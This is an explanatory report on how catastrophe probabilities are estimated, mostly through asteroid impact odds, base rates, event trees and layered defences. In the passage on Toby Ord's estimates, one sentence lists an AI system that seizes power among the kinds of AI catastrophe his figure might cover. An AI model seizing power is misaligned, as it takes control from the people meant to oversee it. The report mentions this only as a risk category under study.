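# Estimating the odds that a catastrophe will not be averted in time

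## What is being estimated

A catastrophe-risk estimate is the probability that a very large disaster, such as an asteroid impact, a pandemic or a nuclear war, will happen within some period. Researchers produce these estimates so that governments and funders can compare dangers and decide which to address first. Many such disasters leave people time to respond between the first warning and the damage, so an estimate for these has to cover both whether the danger arises and whether everything people do about it fails.

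The usual illustration is an asteroid on a collision course. In April 2024, NASA and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency held a two-day exercise about an invented one with about a hundred officials and scientists. NASA's *Quick-Look Report* (2024) describes the scenario's asteroid as most likely 100 to 320 metres across, with a 72% chance of hitting Earth on 12 July 2038, a little over fourteen years away. Telescopes could provide no new data on it for the next seven months.

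That asteroid will strike only if it is heading for Earth, which leaves a 28% chance of a miss, and if people fail to stop it. They could fail at several points. Senior leaders at the exercise wanted to send a spacecraft for a closer look, which would cost between $200 million for a cheap flyby and about $1 billion for a purpose-built rendezvous, but they thought Congress was unlikely to act until an impact was certain. Participants found no adequate process, in the United States or internationally, for deciding on a space mission. Only one method of preventing an impact, ramming an asteroid with a spacecraft to shift its path, had been tried in space, and only once. Any programme would also have to survive fourteen years of budget rounds, elections and staff turnover.

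### The hazard and the response

The two matters combine in one line:

P(catastrophe) = P(hazard) × P(all responses fail, given the hazard)

The hazard is the event that would cause the catastrophe if nothing stopped it, here an asteroid on a collision course. A response is anything people do, after they foresee the hazard or after it begins, that could avert the catastrophe.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an asteroid has a 50% chance of being on a collision course, that governments have a 20% chance of failing to launch a deflection mission in time, and that a mission launched in time has a 25% chance of failing. The chance that the response fails is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40, and the chance of a strike is 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, or 20%. Quoting only the 50% chance of a collision course would overstate the danger by a factor of 2.5. Looking only at the mission's 25% failure rate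 would leave out the chance that no mission launches in time, which accounts for half of the 40% chance that the response fails.

The same rule applies to longer chains. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) surveys 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. Where a disaster has no precedent, they explain, an analyst can break it into steps that do have precedents and multiply the probability of each step given the one before. In one of their examples, an analyst estimated the chance that a crisis like the Cuban one of 1962 ends in nuclear war by multiplying the probabilities of four steps.

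The words "given the hazard" change the answer. If the asteroid in the exercise were on its way, the 72% chance of impact would rise towards 100% once telescopes observed it again. Congress would then be more willing to provide the money, but there would be fewer years left to spend it. The second factor therefore depends on how people would behave as the threat became clear, and on how late it became clear. How they behave while an impact is only likely is a poor guide to either.

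### Before and after the outcome

Both factors are ex ante probabilities: an analyst estimates them from the evidence available before the outcome is known. The estimates for asteroid 2024 YR4 show how such a probability changes as evidence comes in. Early in 2025 astronomers were working out whether it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimated chance rose at first because a growing share of the orbits that still fitted their measurements ended in an impact. The European Space Agency (ESA) article *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* put the peak at 2.8%, on 18 February; observations from the Very Large Telescope halved the figure the next day. NASA's estimate reached 3.1%, a record for an asteroid of that size, and was 0.28% two days later, according to Astronomy's *Asteroid 2024 YR4’s odds of hitting Earth in 2032 are now effectively zero*. By the time the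 Associated Press reported the all-clear, ESA's estimate was 0.001% and NASA's was 0.0017%. Paul Chodas, who runs NASA's centre for tracking such objects, called this "the outcome we expected all along".

He was right, but the 3% was not a mistake either, since a 3% chance of impact means a 97% chance of a miss. One outcome, hit or miss, cannot refute the figure. Testing it would take a long run of cases, in which about three of every hundred asteroids that reached 3% should go on to hit.

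The odds that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth fell because astronomers learned more about its orbit. Pushing it aside with a spacecraft would have lowered the odds in a different sense, by changing the orbit itself. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) surveys the threats to humanity's future, draws this distinction for climate change. Efforts to cut emissions lowered the risk, while evidence that temperatures will respond to emissions less than scientists had feared showed that the risk had always been lower than they thought.

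Hindsight makes the two hard to tell apart. If a mission deflects the asteroid in the invented example, there will be no crater, just as if the asteroid had been going to miss, and a critic can say the money was spent on a false alarm. But the chance of a strike was still 1 in 5 on the evidence available at the time. Likewise, a disaster given odds of one in a thousand can still happen, and that does not show that the people who gave those odds were careless. Beard and colleagues cite a proposal by Gordon Woo to analyse near misses along with completed disasters, because very rare events will be underrepresented in any historical record.

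### Where the number comes from

Past frequency is the firmest basis for an estimate. A base rate is how often events of a given kind have occurred, per year or per case, and the reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, explain the idea with car insurance. An insurer predicts a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, such as those in the same city, and can narrow the class by age or type of car. No class is the single correct one. The choice might change a car accident estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate, but it can change estimates for political events much more. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who points out that a Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal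 from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, each with its own base rate.

Asteroids have base rates too. According to *When to worry about an asteroid impact* (Mehta and Stahl, 2022), objects 50 to 150 metres across strike as often as every thousand years. But once astronomers have found a particular asteroid, its measured orbit is far more informative than the average rate for its size. The 72% in the exercise came from simulated observations of one asteroid's orbit.

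Probability has two common meanings, and catastrophe estimates mix them. Beard and colleagues distinguish the frequency of past events from the degree of belief that a person holds and revises as evidence comes in. A base rate is a frequency, while the chance that Congress pays for a mission in time is a degree of belief, which a person can defend with reasons but cannot look up in a table.

### A question that has an answer

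An estimate means little until its author has fixed the event, the date and the amount of effort.

The event comes first because small changes in it move the number a long way. In NASA's exercise, 72% was the chance of an impact. Modellers also estimated how many people an impact would affect, and in 45% of the cases in which the asteroid hit Earth the answer was nobody. Multiplying their figures by 0.72 gives the chance of each event before any response:

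| Event | Chance if the asteroid hits | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| It affects anyone at all | 55% | 40% |
| It affects more than 1,000 people | 47% | 34% |
| It affects more than 100,000 people | 28% | 20% |
| It affects more than 1 million people | 8% | 6% |
| It affects more than 10 million people | 0.04% | 0.03% |

Anyone who asks for "the risk from this asteroid" could fairly get any of these answers.

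The same thing happens with much vaguer disasters. In a 2003 book, the cosmologist Martin Rees put the chance of civilisation collapsing at 1 in 2. Ord's figure for the next hundred years is 1 in 6. When Lofthouse raised the gap with him in *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (2020), Ord replied, "We're estimating different things." Rees meant any collapse, including one that people might recover from, whereas Ord means an existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction or by an irreversible collapse or dystopia.

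Ord's definition is also hard to apply in some cases. The forum essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* points out that no finite stretch of history can confirm a permanent loss, because recovery could always come later. A forecaster can instead estimate something checkable, such as the chance that the population is below a given number in a given year, but that is a slightly different event. It can also be unclear what a label covers. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a writer who posts as MichaelA lists five kinds of disaster that Ord's 1 in 10 for "unaligned artificial intelligence" might include, from a system that seizes power to one that faithfully serves a malicious owner. He could not tell from the book which of them Ord had counted.

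An estimate is also less useful without a date. Mehta and Stahl write that an asteroid impact is a matter of "when", not "if". That is true if no date is attached, as it would be for any hazard whose yearly chance never falls towards zero. They also tell their readers not to lose sleep over a large asteroid in their own lifetimes. The two statements are consistent, but only the second helps anyone set a budget, because it covers a limited period.

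### How much effort to assume

The condition that authors most often leave unstated is how much effort people will make to prevent the catastrophe. A business-as-usual estimate gives the probability of catastrophe if that effort stays at today's level. An all-things-considered estimate allows for the responses that people are likely to make. A warning of the form "unless we act" describes what will happen if people do nothing.

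The invented asteroid can illustrate all three estimates. The warning is that there is a 50% chance of a strike unless someone launches a mission. If the 40% chance that responses fail reflects present budgets and readiness, the business-as-usual estimate is 20%. If the analyst expects governments to take the threat more seriously as the date approaches, and thinks this will cut the chance of failure to 20%, the all-things-considered estimate is 10%. These numbers do not conflict, because each assumes a different response, and a newspaper would be wrong to present them as a disagreement among three experts.

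The 72% in NASA's exercise was a premise meant to give the participants something hard to discuss. Live Science's *No, NASA hasn't warned of an impending asteroid strike in 2038* recounts that outlets including The Times of India and NDTV nevertheless ran headlines suggesting that the agency had issued a real warning.

Beard and colleagues generally treat the estimates in their survey as business-as-usual figures. They suspect that such figures overstate future risk because the figures leave out new technology and better government. But they note that the figures could also understate it, since economic growth can make global systems more fragile while efforts to reduce risk stay the same. An estimate can also change the risk itself, because a high number may lead people to take a threat more seriously and work harder to reduce it, and if they succeed, the warning will look false afterwards.

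In *The Precipice*, Ord chose to give all-things-considered estimates. He writes that assuming business as usual would have made his figures substantially higher, but misleading, because people will probably respond as the risks grow. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver. Humanity was heading for a game with two bullets in the gun, but he thinks it will remove one before pulling the trigger and might remove the other with a real effort.

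Taken literally, the picture puts the risk at 2 in 6, about 33%, without the extra effort, and at 1 in 6, about 17%, with the effort he expects. In the terms of the formula, the added effort halves the chance that every response fails. The 1 in 6 therefore contains a forecast of human behaviour, and it can stand for a spread of futures:

P(catastrophe) = the sum, over levels of effort, of P(that level) × P(catastrophe, given that level)

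Suppose, again with invented weights, that there is a 1 in 4 chance that effort stays where it is and both bullets remain, a 1 in 2 chance that added effort removes one, and a 1 in 4 chance that it removes both. The total risk is 1/4 × 2/6 + 1/2 × 1/6 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/6. This figure doesn't justify relaxing, because it already includes the chance that people will do more. If they don't, the risk is 2 in 6. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on evidence about whether people respond to growing danger.

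These figures, including the two bullets, are Ord's judgements rather than measurements. He asks readers not to treat them as completely objective, and says that each could easily be three times higher or lower. The total could therefore be anywhere from 1 in 18 to 1 in 2, a range much wider than the difference between one bullet and two. The comparison may still be sounder than either figure alone, if whatever makes one too high also makes the other too high. MichaelA found even a factor of three surprisingly confident for this subject. Narayanan and Kapoor go further. They consider a probability a guess if it has neither a reference class nor a tested theory behind it, and they object to governments acting on it.

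### Why asteroids are the standard example

Most of that criticism does not apply to asteroids. Astronomers can estimate how often they strike by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to the large ones that nobody has seen. TechSpot reported that Lindley Johnson, planetary defense officer emeritus at NASA, called a large impact "potentially the only natural disaster" that people can predict years ahead and act to prevent. NASA tested deflection in September 2022 by crashing its DART spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos, which changed the asteroid's path.

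Narayanan and Kapoor accept the asteroid estimates but warn against using them to make estimates of other risks seem credible. They argue that the method works only because an asteroid is a purely physical system, and that it does not carry over to hazards that depend on technology and politics. That is a fair description of the first factor in the formula, but the second factor is political even for asteroids. In NASA's exercise, the 72% chance of impact came from orbital mechanics, which could not be used to calculate the chance that Congress would pay for a spacecraft in time.

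## How likely the hazard is

Asteroids at least 140 metres across are large enough to devastate a region. Nobody has ever recorded one hitting Earth, so astronomers calculate the base rate for such impacts from the asteroids now orbiting near Earth. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the simplest calculations of this kind, which six undergraduates carried out for asteroids of this size as a semester project.

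### Three impacts among five million asteroids

The calculation needs two numbers: the yearly chance that a typical near-Earth asteroid hits Earth, and the number of such asteroids.

To find the yearly chance, the students generated 5 million imaginary asteroids with NEOMOD2, a statistical model of the population near Earth. Its makers started from the asteroids that one telescope survey had seen and corrected for those it would tend to miss. The students then followed each one for 150 years using Horizons, NASA's service for computing the paths of bodies in the solar system. Three of the 5 million hit Earth.

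Five million asteroids over 150 years make 750 million asteroid-years, so the rate is

3 ÷ 750,000,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁹ impacts per asteroid per year

Astronomers had found 10,502 real asteroids of this size by the middle of 2023. Three studies had estimated what share of the total this was, with answers from 38% to 55%. Nugent and colleagues took the average, 46%, which implies about 22,800 asteroids in all. Multiplying the two numbers gives

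22,800 × 4 × 10⁻⁹ = 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ impacts per year

That is one impact every 11,000 years on average. Over 71 years, the average human lifetime, the chance of an impact is about 0.65%, or 1 in 155.

Nugent and colleagues point out that an asteroid impact anywhere on Earth is more likely than a lightning strike on any one person. They cite US figures of 277 strikes a year among 320 million people, which gives each person about a 0.006% lifetime chance of being struck, roughly a hundredth of the asteroid figure. But the asteroid could hit an empty stretch of ocean, so the comparison does not show that an asteroid is more likely than lightning to hurt a given person.

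### How much uncertainty three impacts leave

Three impacts are a small sample for estimating a rate. Nugent and colleagues acknowledge this and recalculate the estimate with one impact fewer and with one more. They present the result as a rough check, but it makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

The Poisson distribution allows a better check. It gives the chance of seeing any particular number of independent events, for a given average. An analyst can try out different averages and keep the ones that make a result of three unsurprising. If the true average were 0.62 impacts per simulation, there would be only a 2.5% chance of getting three or more. If it were 8.77, there would be only a 2.5% chance of getting three or fewer. The averages between those limits make up the exact 95% interval. Each simulated impact stands for about 3 × 10⁻⁵ real impacts a year, which gives these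 results:

| | Impacts in the simulation | Impacts per year | Chance over 71 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 3 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.65% |
| One impact fewer | 2 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.43% |
| One impact more | 4 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.85% |
| Bottom of the 95% interval | 0.62 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.13% |
| Top of the 95% interval | 8.77 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.9% |

The rate could therefore be anything from one impact every 53,000 years to one every 3,750. The number of asteroids adds much less uncertainty. Using 38% or 55% instead of 46% for the share already found changes the answer by about a fifth.

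More computing would remove most of this uncertainty. A simulation a hundred times larger would produce about 300 impacts, and the interval would shrink to roughly 11% either side of the estimate. Historians of wars or pandemics cannot rerun the past to get a longer record.

The NEOMOD2 team published an impact rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, less than half the students' figure. At that lower rate, the students' simulation would produce 1.3 impacts on average but three or more about 15% of the time, so the two rates are compatible.

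### Earlier estimates, and what surveys have removed

Nugent and colleagues list eight estimates of the rate, including their own, going back to 1941. The lowest are about 10⁻⁵ a year, from Watson in 1941 and Granvik and colleagues in 2018. The highest is 5 × 10⁻⁴, from Toon and colleagues in 1997. Nugent and colleagues call the figures roughly constant, but they span a fiftyfold range, and three of the eight fall outside the exact interval above. Still, the other five lie between 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, and there is no upward trend.

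The lack of a trend suggests that early surveys did not miss a whole class of dangerous asteroids. Astronomers found thousands of new asteroids in those decades, and a missed class should have raised later estimates. Nugent and colleagues conclude that the asteroids still to be discovered probably have orbits like those of the known ones. Their conclusion and the 0.65% both exclude objects from outside the solar system, of which they counted only two, and comets that take a very long time to orbit the Sun. Such comets can arrive three times as fast as an asteroid, and so with nine times the energy for the same mass.

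Surveys have also ruled out part of the risk. The rate of 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ is an average over all 22,800 asteroids, but astronomers have worked out the orbits of the ones they have found, and none has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth. The remaining risk comes from the 54% that nobody has found. If those are typical of the whole population, the rate falls to about 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or 0.35% over 71 years. Nugent and colleagues put the reduction at 38% to 55%, depending on which estimate of the share found is right.

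As with 2024 YR4, the risk fell because astronomers learned more about orbits. The surveys could also have raised it. At the students' rate, there is about a 0.9% chance that one of the 22,800 will hit in the next century. If one is going to, a complete survey would find it and push the odds towards 100%. US law required NASA to find 90% of them by 2020. A survey that reached 90% and found no impactor would leave a rate of about 9 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or one impact every 110,000 years.

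### When the event has never happened

Many hazards have no past events to count. Dividing zero events by any number of years gives a rate of zero, which is too low for anything that could happen.

If an event has not happened in n years, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n for its yearly chance, with 95% confidence. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of n years in a row without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3, which means p is about 3/n.

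If none of the students' 5 million simulated asteroids had hit, the upper limit would have been 3 ÷ 750 million, or 4 × 10⁻⁹ per asteroid per year. They estimated the same rate from three impacts, so a simulation with no impacts would not have ruled out that rate.

Real records are usually much shorter. Two rival powers have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and 77 years have passed without a nuclear war. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 4% for the chance of a nuclear war each year. At that rate, the chance of one in the next 77 years would be about 95%. The record is therefore compatible with both very little danger and near-certain war within a lifetime.

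Laplace's rule of succession is one way to get a best estimate rather than an upper limit. It adds two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without. For nuclear war this gives 1 ÷ 79, or 1.3% a year. Adding these years assumes that every possible rate was equally likely before the record began, and anyone with reason to think otherwise should use a different figure.

### Extending a curve from small events to large ones

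Where small events are common, analysts can fit a curve to them and extend it to the large ones. D'Abramo (2010), in *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements*, gives a formula of this kind for asteroids at least D metres across:

impacts per year = 20 × D^(−2.4)

Doubling the diameter divides the rate by about 5. At 140 metres the formula gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ impacts a year, or one every 7,000 years, which is within the students' interval. At 10 kilometres, the size of the asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs, it gives one every 200 million years.

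A small error in the exponent causes a large error in the estimated rate when the curve is extended far beyond the data. Suppose an analyst fits an exponent of 2.4 to asteroids 10 metres across and extends the curve to 10 kilometres. If the true exponent is 2.2, the real rate for 10-kilometre asteroids is about four times the calculated one.

The curve may also have the wrong shape. D'Abramo notes that his formula only approximates the data. It gives an impact about every 900 years for asteroids of 60 metres and over, but Davide Farnocchia of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used about 5,000 years for asteroids of roughly that size when he briefed other astronomers on 2024 YR4 (Farnocchia 2025, *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*).

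Astronomers can correct the curve by counting asteroids of each size, but nobody can count future wars or pandemics. Large events may also do harm in ways that small ones do not. A 140-metre asteroid can fall in the ocean and kill nobody, while a much larger one could throw up enough dust to stop photosynthesis. Deaths from smaller asteroids therefore can't be used to estimate deaths from much larger ones, even if one curve describes how often both strike.

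### What humanity's survival shows

Human extinction has the longest record without an event, since *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used this record to put upper limits on the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes. If that chance were 1 in 14,000, the chance of the species lasting this long would be less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would be 10%. They conclude that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. The rule of three gives a limit between those two figures, 1 in 67,000.

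Applying the same method to the whole genus *Homo*, which goes back about two million years, puts the risk of extinction from natural causes probably below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century. This limit covers every natural cause, including those nobody has thought of, which a list of separate hazards would miss.

One objection is that people can only look back on a history in which their ancestors survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call the resulting gap in the record an "anthropic shadow". If a disaster would have left nobody to study it, everyone who studies the past will find that it never happened, whether such disasters are rare or common. On this view, a clean record provides no evidence about the danger. The problem is worst for recent disasters, because new observers might have had time to evolve after an ancient one.

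People disagree about whether to treat their own existence as evidence or take it for granted from the start. Suppose that half of all planets are safe, and that on the other half an intelligent species has a 90% chance of dying out within 200,000 years. Out of 100 species on each kind of planet, all 100 survive on the safe planets and 10 survive on the dangerous ones. Some would say that a member of a surviving species should raise its estimate of the chance that its planet is safe from 50% to 91%, because 100 of the 110 surviving species live on safe planets. Others would keep the estimate at 50%, because survivors on either kind of planet are bound to find that their species has never died out.

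The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad story supports treating our survival as evidence. Fifty marksmen shoot at a prisoner and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Those who accept the anthropic shadow can answer that the prisoner existed before the shooting, whereas we did not exist before the history that produced us. Philosophers have not settled the matter.

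For natural hazards, there are ways to reduce this problem. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare their bound with how long other mammal species typically last, including species related to humans. The bound is consistent with the record of other mammals, which could die out and still leave people to notice. The base rate for asteroids is even less exposed to the problem, because Nugent and colleagues derived it from asteroids now in orbit, which astronomers can count regardless of what happened to our ancestors.

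### New technologies and the choice of reference class

Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors say their bound does not cover dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear or biological war. People survived volcanoes, asteroids and natural diseases for 200,000 years, but for nearly all of that time nobody had a nuclear weapon or could alter a virus.

A new technology has a short record, and its early years may be a poor guide to its later ones. The Poisson method treats each year as another draw from the same distribution. That is reasonable for asteroids, whose orbits change slowly, but the number of nuclear weapons, the states that own them and the systems that control them have all changed a great deal since 1949. A technology can also become cheaper, so that many more people can misuse it.

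The choice of reference class therefore decides the answer. If someone asks how likely a new technology is to destroy civilisation next year, an analyst could apply the 95% limit to any of these records:

| Reference class | Years without the event | Upper limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| Years in which humanity has existed | 200,000 | 0.0015% |
| Years in which rival powers have had nuclear weapons | 77 | 4% |
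| Years since the new technology appeared (invented figure) | 10 | 26% |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, yet the limits differ by a factor of more than 17,000. The longest record gives the most reassuring limit but is the least relevant, because the technology was absent for almost all of it. The shortest record is the most relevant, but it rules out very little. An analyst who wants a narrower estimate has to understand how the technology could cause harm, and the estimate will then depend more on that understanding than on any count.

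Estimates of the hazard can differ widely even for asteroids. In December 2004, astronomers gave a newly found asteroid, later called Apophis, a 1 in 38 chance of hitting Earth in 2029. D'Abramo proposes instead to take the number of asteroids of that size that hit Earth each year and divide it by the number of new ones for which astronomers announce a possible impact each year. For an asteroid like Apophis, this gives less than one in a million. He argues that this figure is the better guide to what will happen after an alert.

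The base rate is a good guide for somebody who knows only that an asteroid is on the list. Most listed asteroids have tiny chances of impact, but the measured orbit of Apophis had already set it apart from them. The low base rate is also no reason to lower the 1 in 38 estimate. Impacts are rare because Earth is a small target in a very large space. By the time astronomers announced the estimate, their measurements had ruled out nearly all of that space, and Earth's presence in part of what remained did not make the asteroid less likely to pass through that part.

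### The odds for one asteroid

A telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed Earth. Three monitoring centres soon gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA (Borzych, 2025). The estimate later peaked at about 3%.

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which links observatories around the world, has to issue a formal warning when an asteroid over 10 metres across has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. All three centres' estimates for the asteroid 2024 YR4 passed 1% on 27 January 2025. Two days later the network notified the United Nations, quoting a 1.3% chance. This was its first such warning outside an exercise.

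| Date | Chance of hitting Earth | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% | |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | |
| 27 January 2025 | passes 1% | |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | |
| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% | |
| 24 February 2025 | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| 2 April 2025 | near zero | 3.8% |
| June 2025 | near zero | 4.3% |
| 5 March 2026 | near zero | zero |

The Earth figures up to the peak are NASA's. The other two centres peaked lower, at 2.8% and 2.3%, because they weighted the observations differently. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the 0.004%, or 1 chance in 26,000, on behalf of all three centres.

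The Moon was still a possible target. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) estimates that a strike would have released energy equal to about 6.5 million tonnes of TNT and dug a crater about a kilometre wide. Strickland reports in *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon* that astronomers expected to wait until 2028 for a better estimate, because the asteroid had become too faint to see from the ground. Then a team found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might detect it. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the asteroid will pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km.

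### Why the odds rise before they collapse

Each measurement of an asteroid's position has some error, so many slightly different orbits fit the data. Computers sample those orbits, project each one forward in time, and calculate what share hit Earth. A 3.1% chance of impact means that about 31 in every 1,000 possible orbits, weighted by how well they fit the data, hit Earth.

A one-dimensional example shows what happens as the measurements improve. Suppose that on the date in question the asteroid will cross a straight line through Earth, and that Earth covers about 13,000 km of that line. The best estimate is that the asteroid will cross 100,000 km from Earth's centre, and the error follows a normal curve. Each round of observations halves the standard deviation and, for simplicity, leaves the best estimate unchanged.

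| Standard deviation of the error | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| 400,000 km | 1.3% |
| 200,000 km | 2.3% |
| 100,000 km | 3.1% |
| 50,000 km | 1.4% |
| 25,000 km | 0.008% |

At first the possible crossing points are spread so thinly that few of them fall on Earth. As the spread shrinks, they bunch up around the best estimate, and a larger share falls on Earth because it is close by. The chance peaks when the standard deviation equals the distance from the best estimate to Earth, here 100,000 km. After that, Earth is in the tail of the curve and the chance drops very quickly. In this example the chance rose at first even though the asteroid was always going to miss and the measurements improved at every step.

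Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) explain in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* that telescopes about 2 metres across supplied much of the data as the odds of an impact climbed to 3%. Moonlight then stopped observations for about a week. When they resumed, the asteroid was so faint that only larger telescopes could follow it, and their measurements in the second half of February brought the odds down. For Apophis, astronomers found archived images from three months before its discovery, and the longer track ruled out the 2029 impact within days.

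Borzych notes that the odds of impact fall quickly for most newly flagged asteroids. The public hears mainly about those whose odds have risen, so a rise looks more common than it is.

### Today's odds and tomorrow's

On the day its own estimate reached 2.8%, ESA (2025) called the rising probability "an expected result". In one sense it can't have been. If astronomers knew that tomorrow's figure would be higher, they would already have a reason to raise today's. A sound estimate has to equal the average of the estimates that might replace it:

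today's probability = the sum, over the possible results of the next observations, of P(that result) × P(hit, given that result)

New observations can still be more likely to raise the estimated chance of impact than to lower it. Suppose the chance is 1% today, and there is a 2 in 3 chance that new observations will raise it to 1.4%. The other third of the time, they must lower it to 0.2% to keep the average at 1% (2/3 × 1.4% + 1/3 × 0.2% = 1%). The one-dimensional example left out the falls because it held the best estimate fixed, but real measurements could have moved that estimate further from Earth at any step.

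The rule also limits how often an estimate can climb. An asteroid with a 0.5% chance of impact has at most a 1 in 2 chance of ever reaching 1%. If half of such asteroids reached 1%, and 1% of those hit Earth, those impacts would account for the whole 0.5%. By the same reasoning, no more than about 1 in 60 asteroids that start at 0.05% should reach 3.1%.

This makes one forecast from January 2025 hard to understand. Borzych reproduces a graphic in which Farnocchia gave a 70% chance that the odds for 2024 YR4 would pass 1%. That implies a current estimate of at least 0.7%, but NASA's figure was about 0.5% on 21 January. The other two centres had 0.99% and 0.89% at around that time, which would fit the forecast better. The odds did pass 1%, but that doesn't show which starting figure was sounder.

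In one real case, a single set of observations by the Webb telescope settled whether an asteroid would hit the Moon. De Wit and colleagues give the asteroid's predicted position along one line, before and after those observations. Beforehand, the best estimate was 8,500 km from the near edge of the strip of positions that meant an impact. The strip was 2,630 km wide, and the standard deviation of the estimate was 23,000 km. A normal curve with those values puts 4.2% of the probability inside the strip, close to the published 4.3%. Webb's observations cut the standard deviation to 720 km. If the new best estimate had been in the middle of the strip, the chance of an impact would have risen to about 93%. It was some 20,000 km outside the strip, about 28 standard deviations away, so the chance fell to zero.

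### What the all-clear says about the 3.1%

Astronomers therefore had good reason to expect an all-clear even while the odds were rising. On 4 February 2025, two weeks before the peak, Farnocchia told the warning network that the impact probability would likely fall below 0.1%, though it could exceed 20% in the worst case. The later all-clear was the outcome he had considered most likely, and a single miss does not show that the 3.1% estimate was wrong.

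A long run of alerts could show whether the odds are accurate, and the few so far allow a first check. Farnocchia reasoned that if asteroids of this size hit every 5,000 years, 1% alerts should be a hundred times as common, or about one every 50 years. At that rate, we would expect about 0.4 alerts in just over 20 years, but there have been two, Apophis and 2024 YR4. Two is a little high, but it is compatible with any average from 0.24 to 7.2, by the same Poisson method used for the students' three impacts. It would take centuries of alerts to show whether the odds are too high by a factor of two.

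A more practical test is to compare an asteroid's predicted position with its actual one, which astronomers can do even if the asteroid misses. Before Webb looked for 2024 YR4 in February 2026, astronomers had predicted its position, with a margin of error. De Wit and colleagues found it half a standard deviation from that prediction. If the margin had been far too narrow, the asteroid would probably have been several standard deviations away. One such result cannot prove that every margin is right, but it is direct evidence about the orbit and its error, which astronomers use to calculate the chance of an impact.

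## The chance that every safeguard fails

Safeguards such as deflection missions and food stores could prevent an asteroid on a collision course from causing a catastrophe, so an analyst has to estimate the chance that they all fail.

### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) sorts the safeguards against extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening. Response keeps it from becoming global, as when health workers contain an outbreak in one city. Resilience keeps enough people alive to rebuild after a global catastrophe, and it includes food stores and people who happen to be out of reach, such as submarine crews. The paper uses "response" more narrowly than the earlier sections of this report do, since it counts deflecting an asteroid as prevention.

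A hazard causes extinction only if it gets past all three layers:

P(extinction) = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that prevention fails and a catastrophe happens, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

For a very large asteroid on a collision course, c might be 20%, g 95% and e 1% (all invented figures), which gives a 0.19% chance of extinction. Halving any one of the three halves that chance, so a better deflection programme that cut c from 20% to 10% would reduce it as much as food stores that cut e from 1% to 0.5%, although the cut in c is 20 times larger in percentage points.

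Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which of the three probabilities they can halve the most times with their budget. For a large asteroid, it is unlikely to be g, because the damage is global almost at once and people could do little to contain it. Where every layer has a decent chance of stopping a hazard, they recommend spending on all three, since each layer gets harder to improve once the cheap improvements have been made. The advice to spend on all three is for large budgets, because a small one may run out before a second layer becomes a better use of the money.

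They also say they left out interactions between the layers. In a pandemic, for example, traffic restrictions could slow both the disease and research on a treatment. Such interactions are the hardest part of the estimate because each factor in the formula is a probability given that the earlier layers have failed.

### Event trees

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance that every safeguard fails using a diagram called an event tree. It begins with an event and splits at each safeguard into a branch where the safeguard works and a branch where it fails.

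A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, and many of the pumps that cool it need electricity. If the plant loses its outside supply, it relies on diesel generators. Here is a small tree for an invented plant with two of them:

| After the plant loses outside power | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A works | 95% | 95% |
| A fails, generator B works | 5% × 90% | 4.5% |
| Both fail, operators restore power in time | 5% × 10% × 80% | 0.4% |
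| Both fail, operators are too late, the core is damaged | 5% × 10% × 20% | 0.1% |

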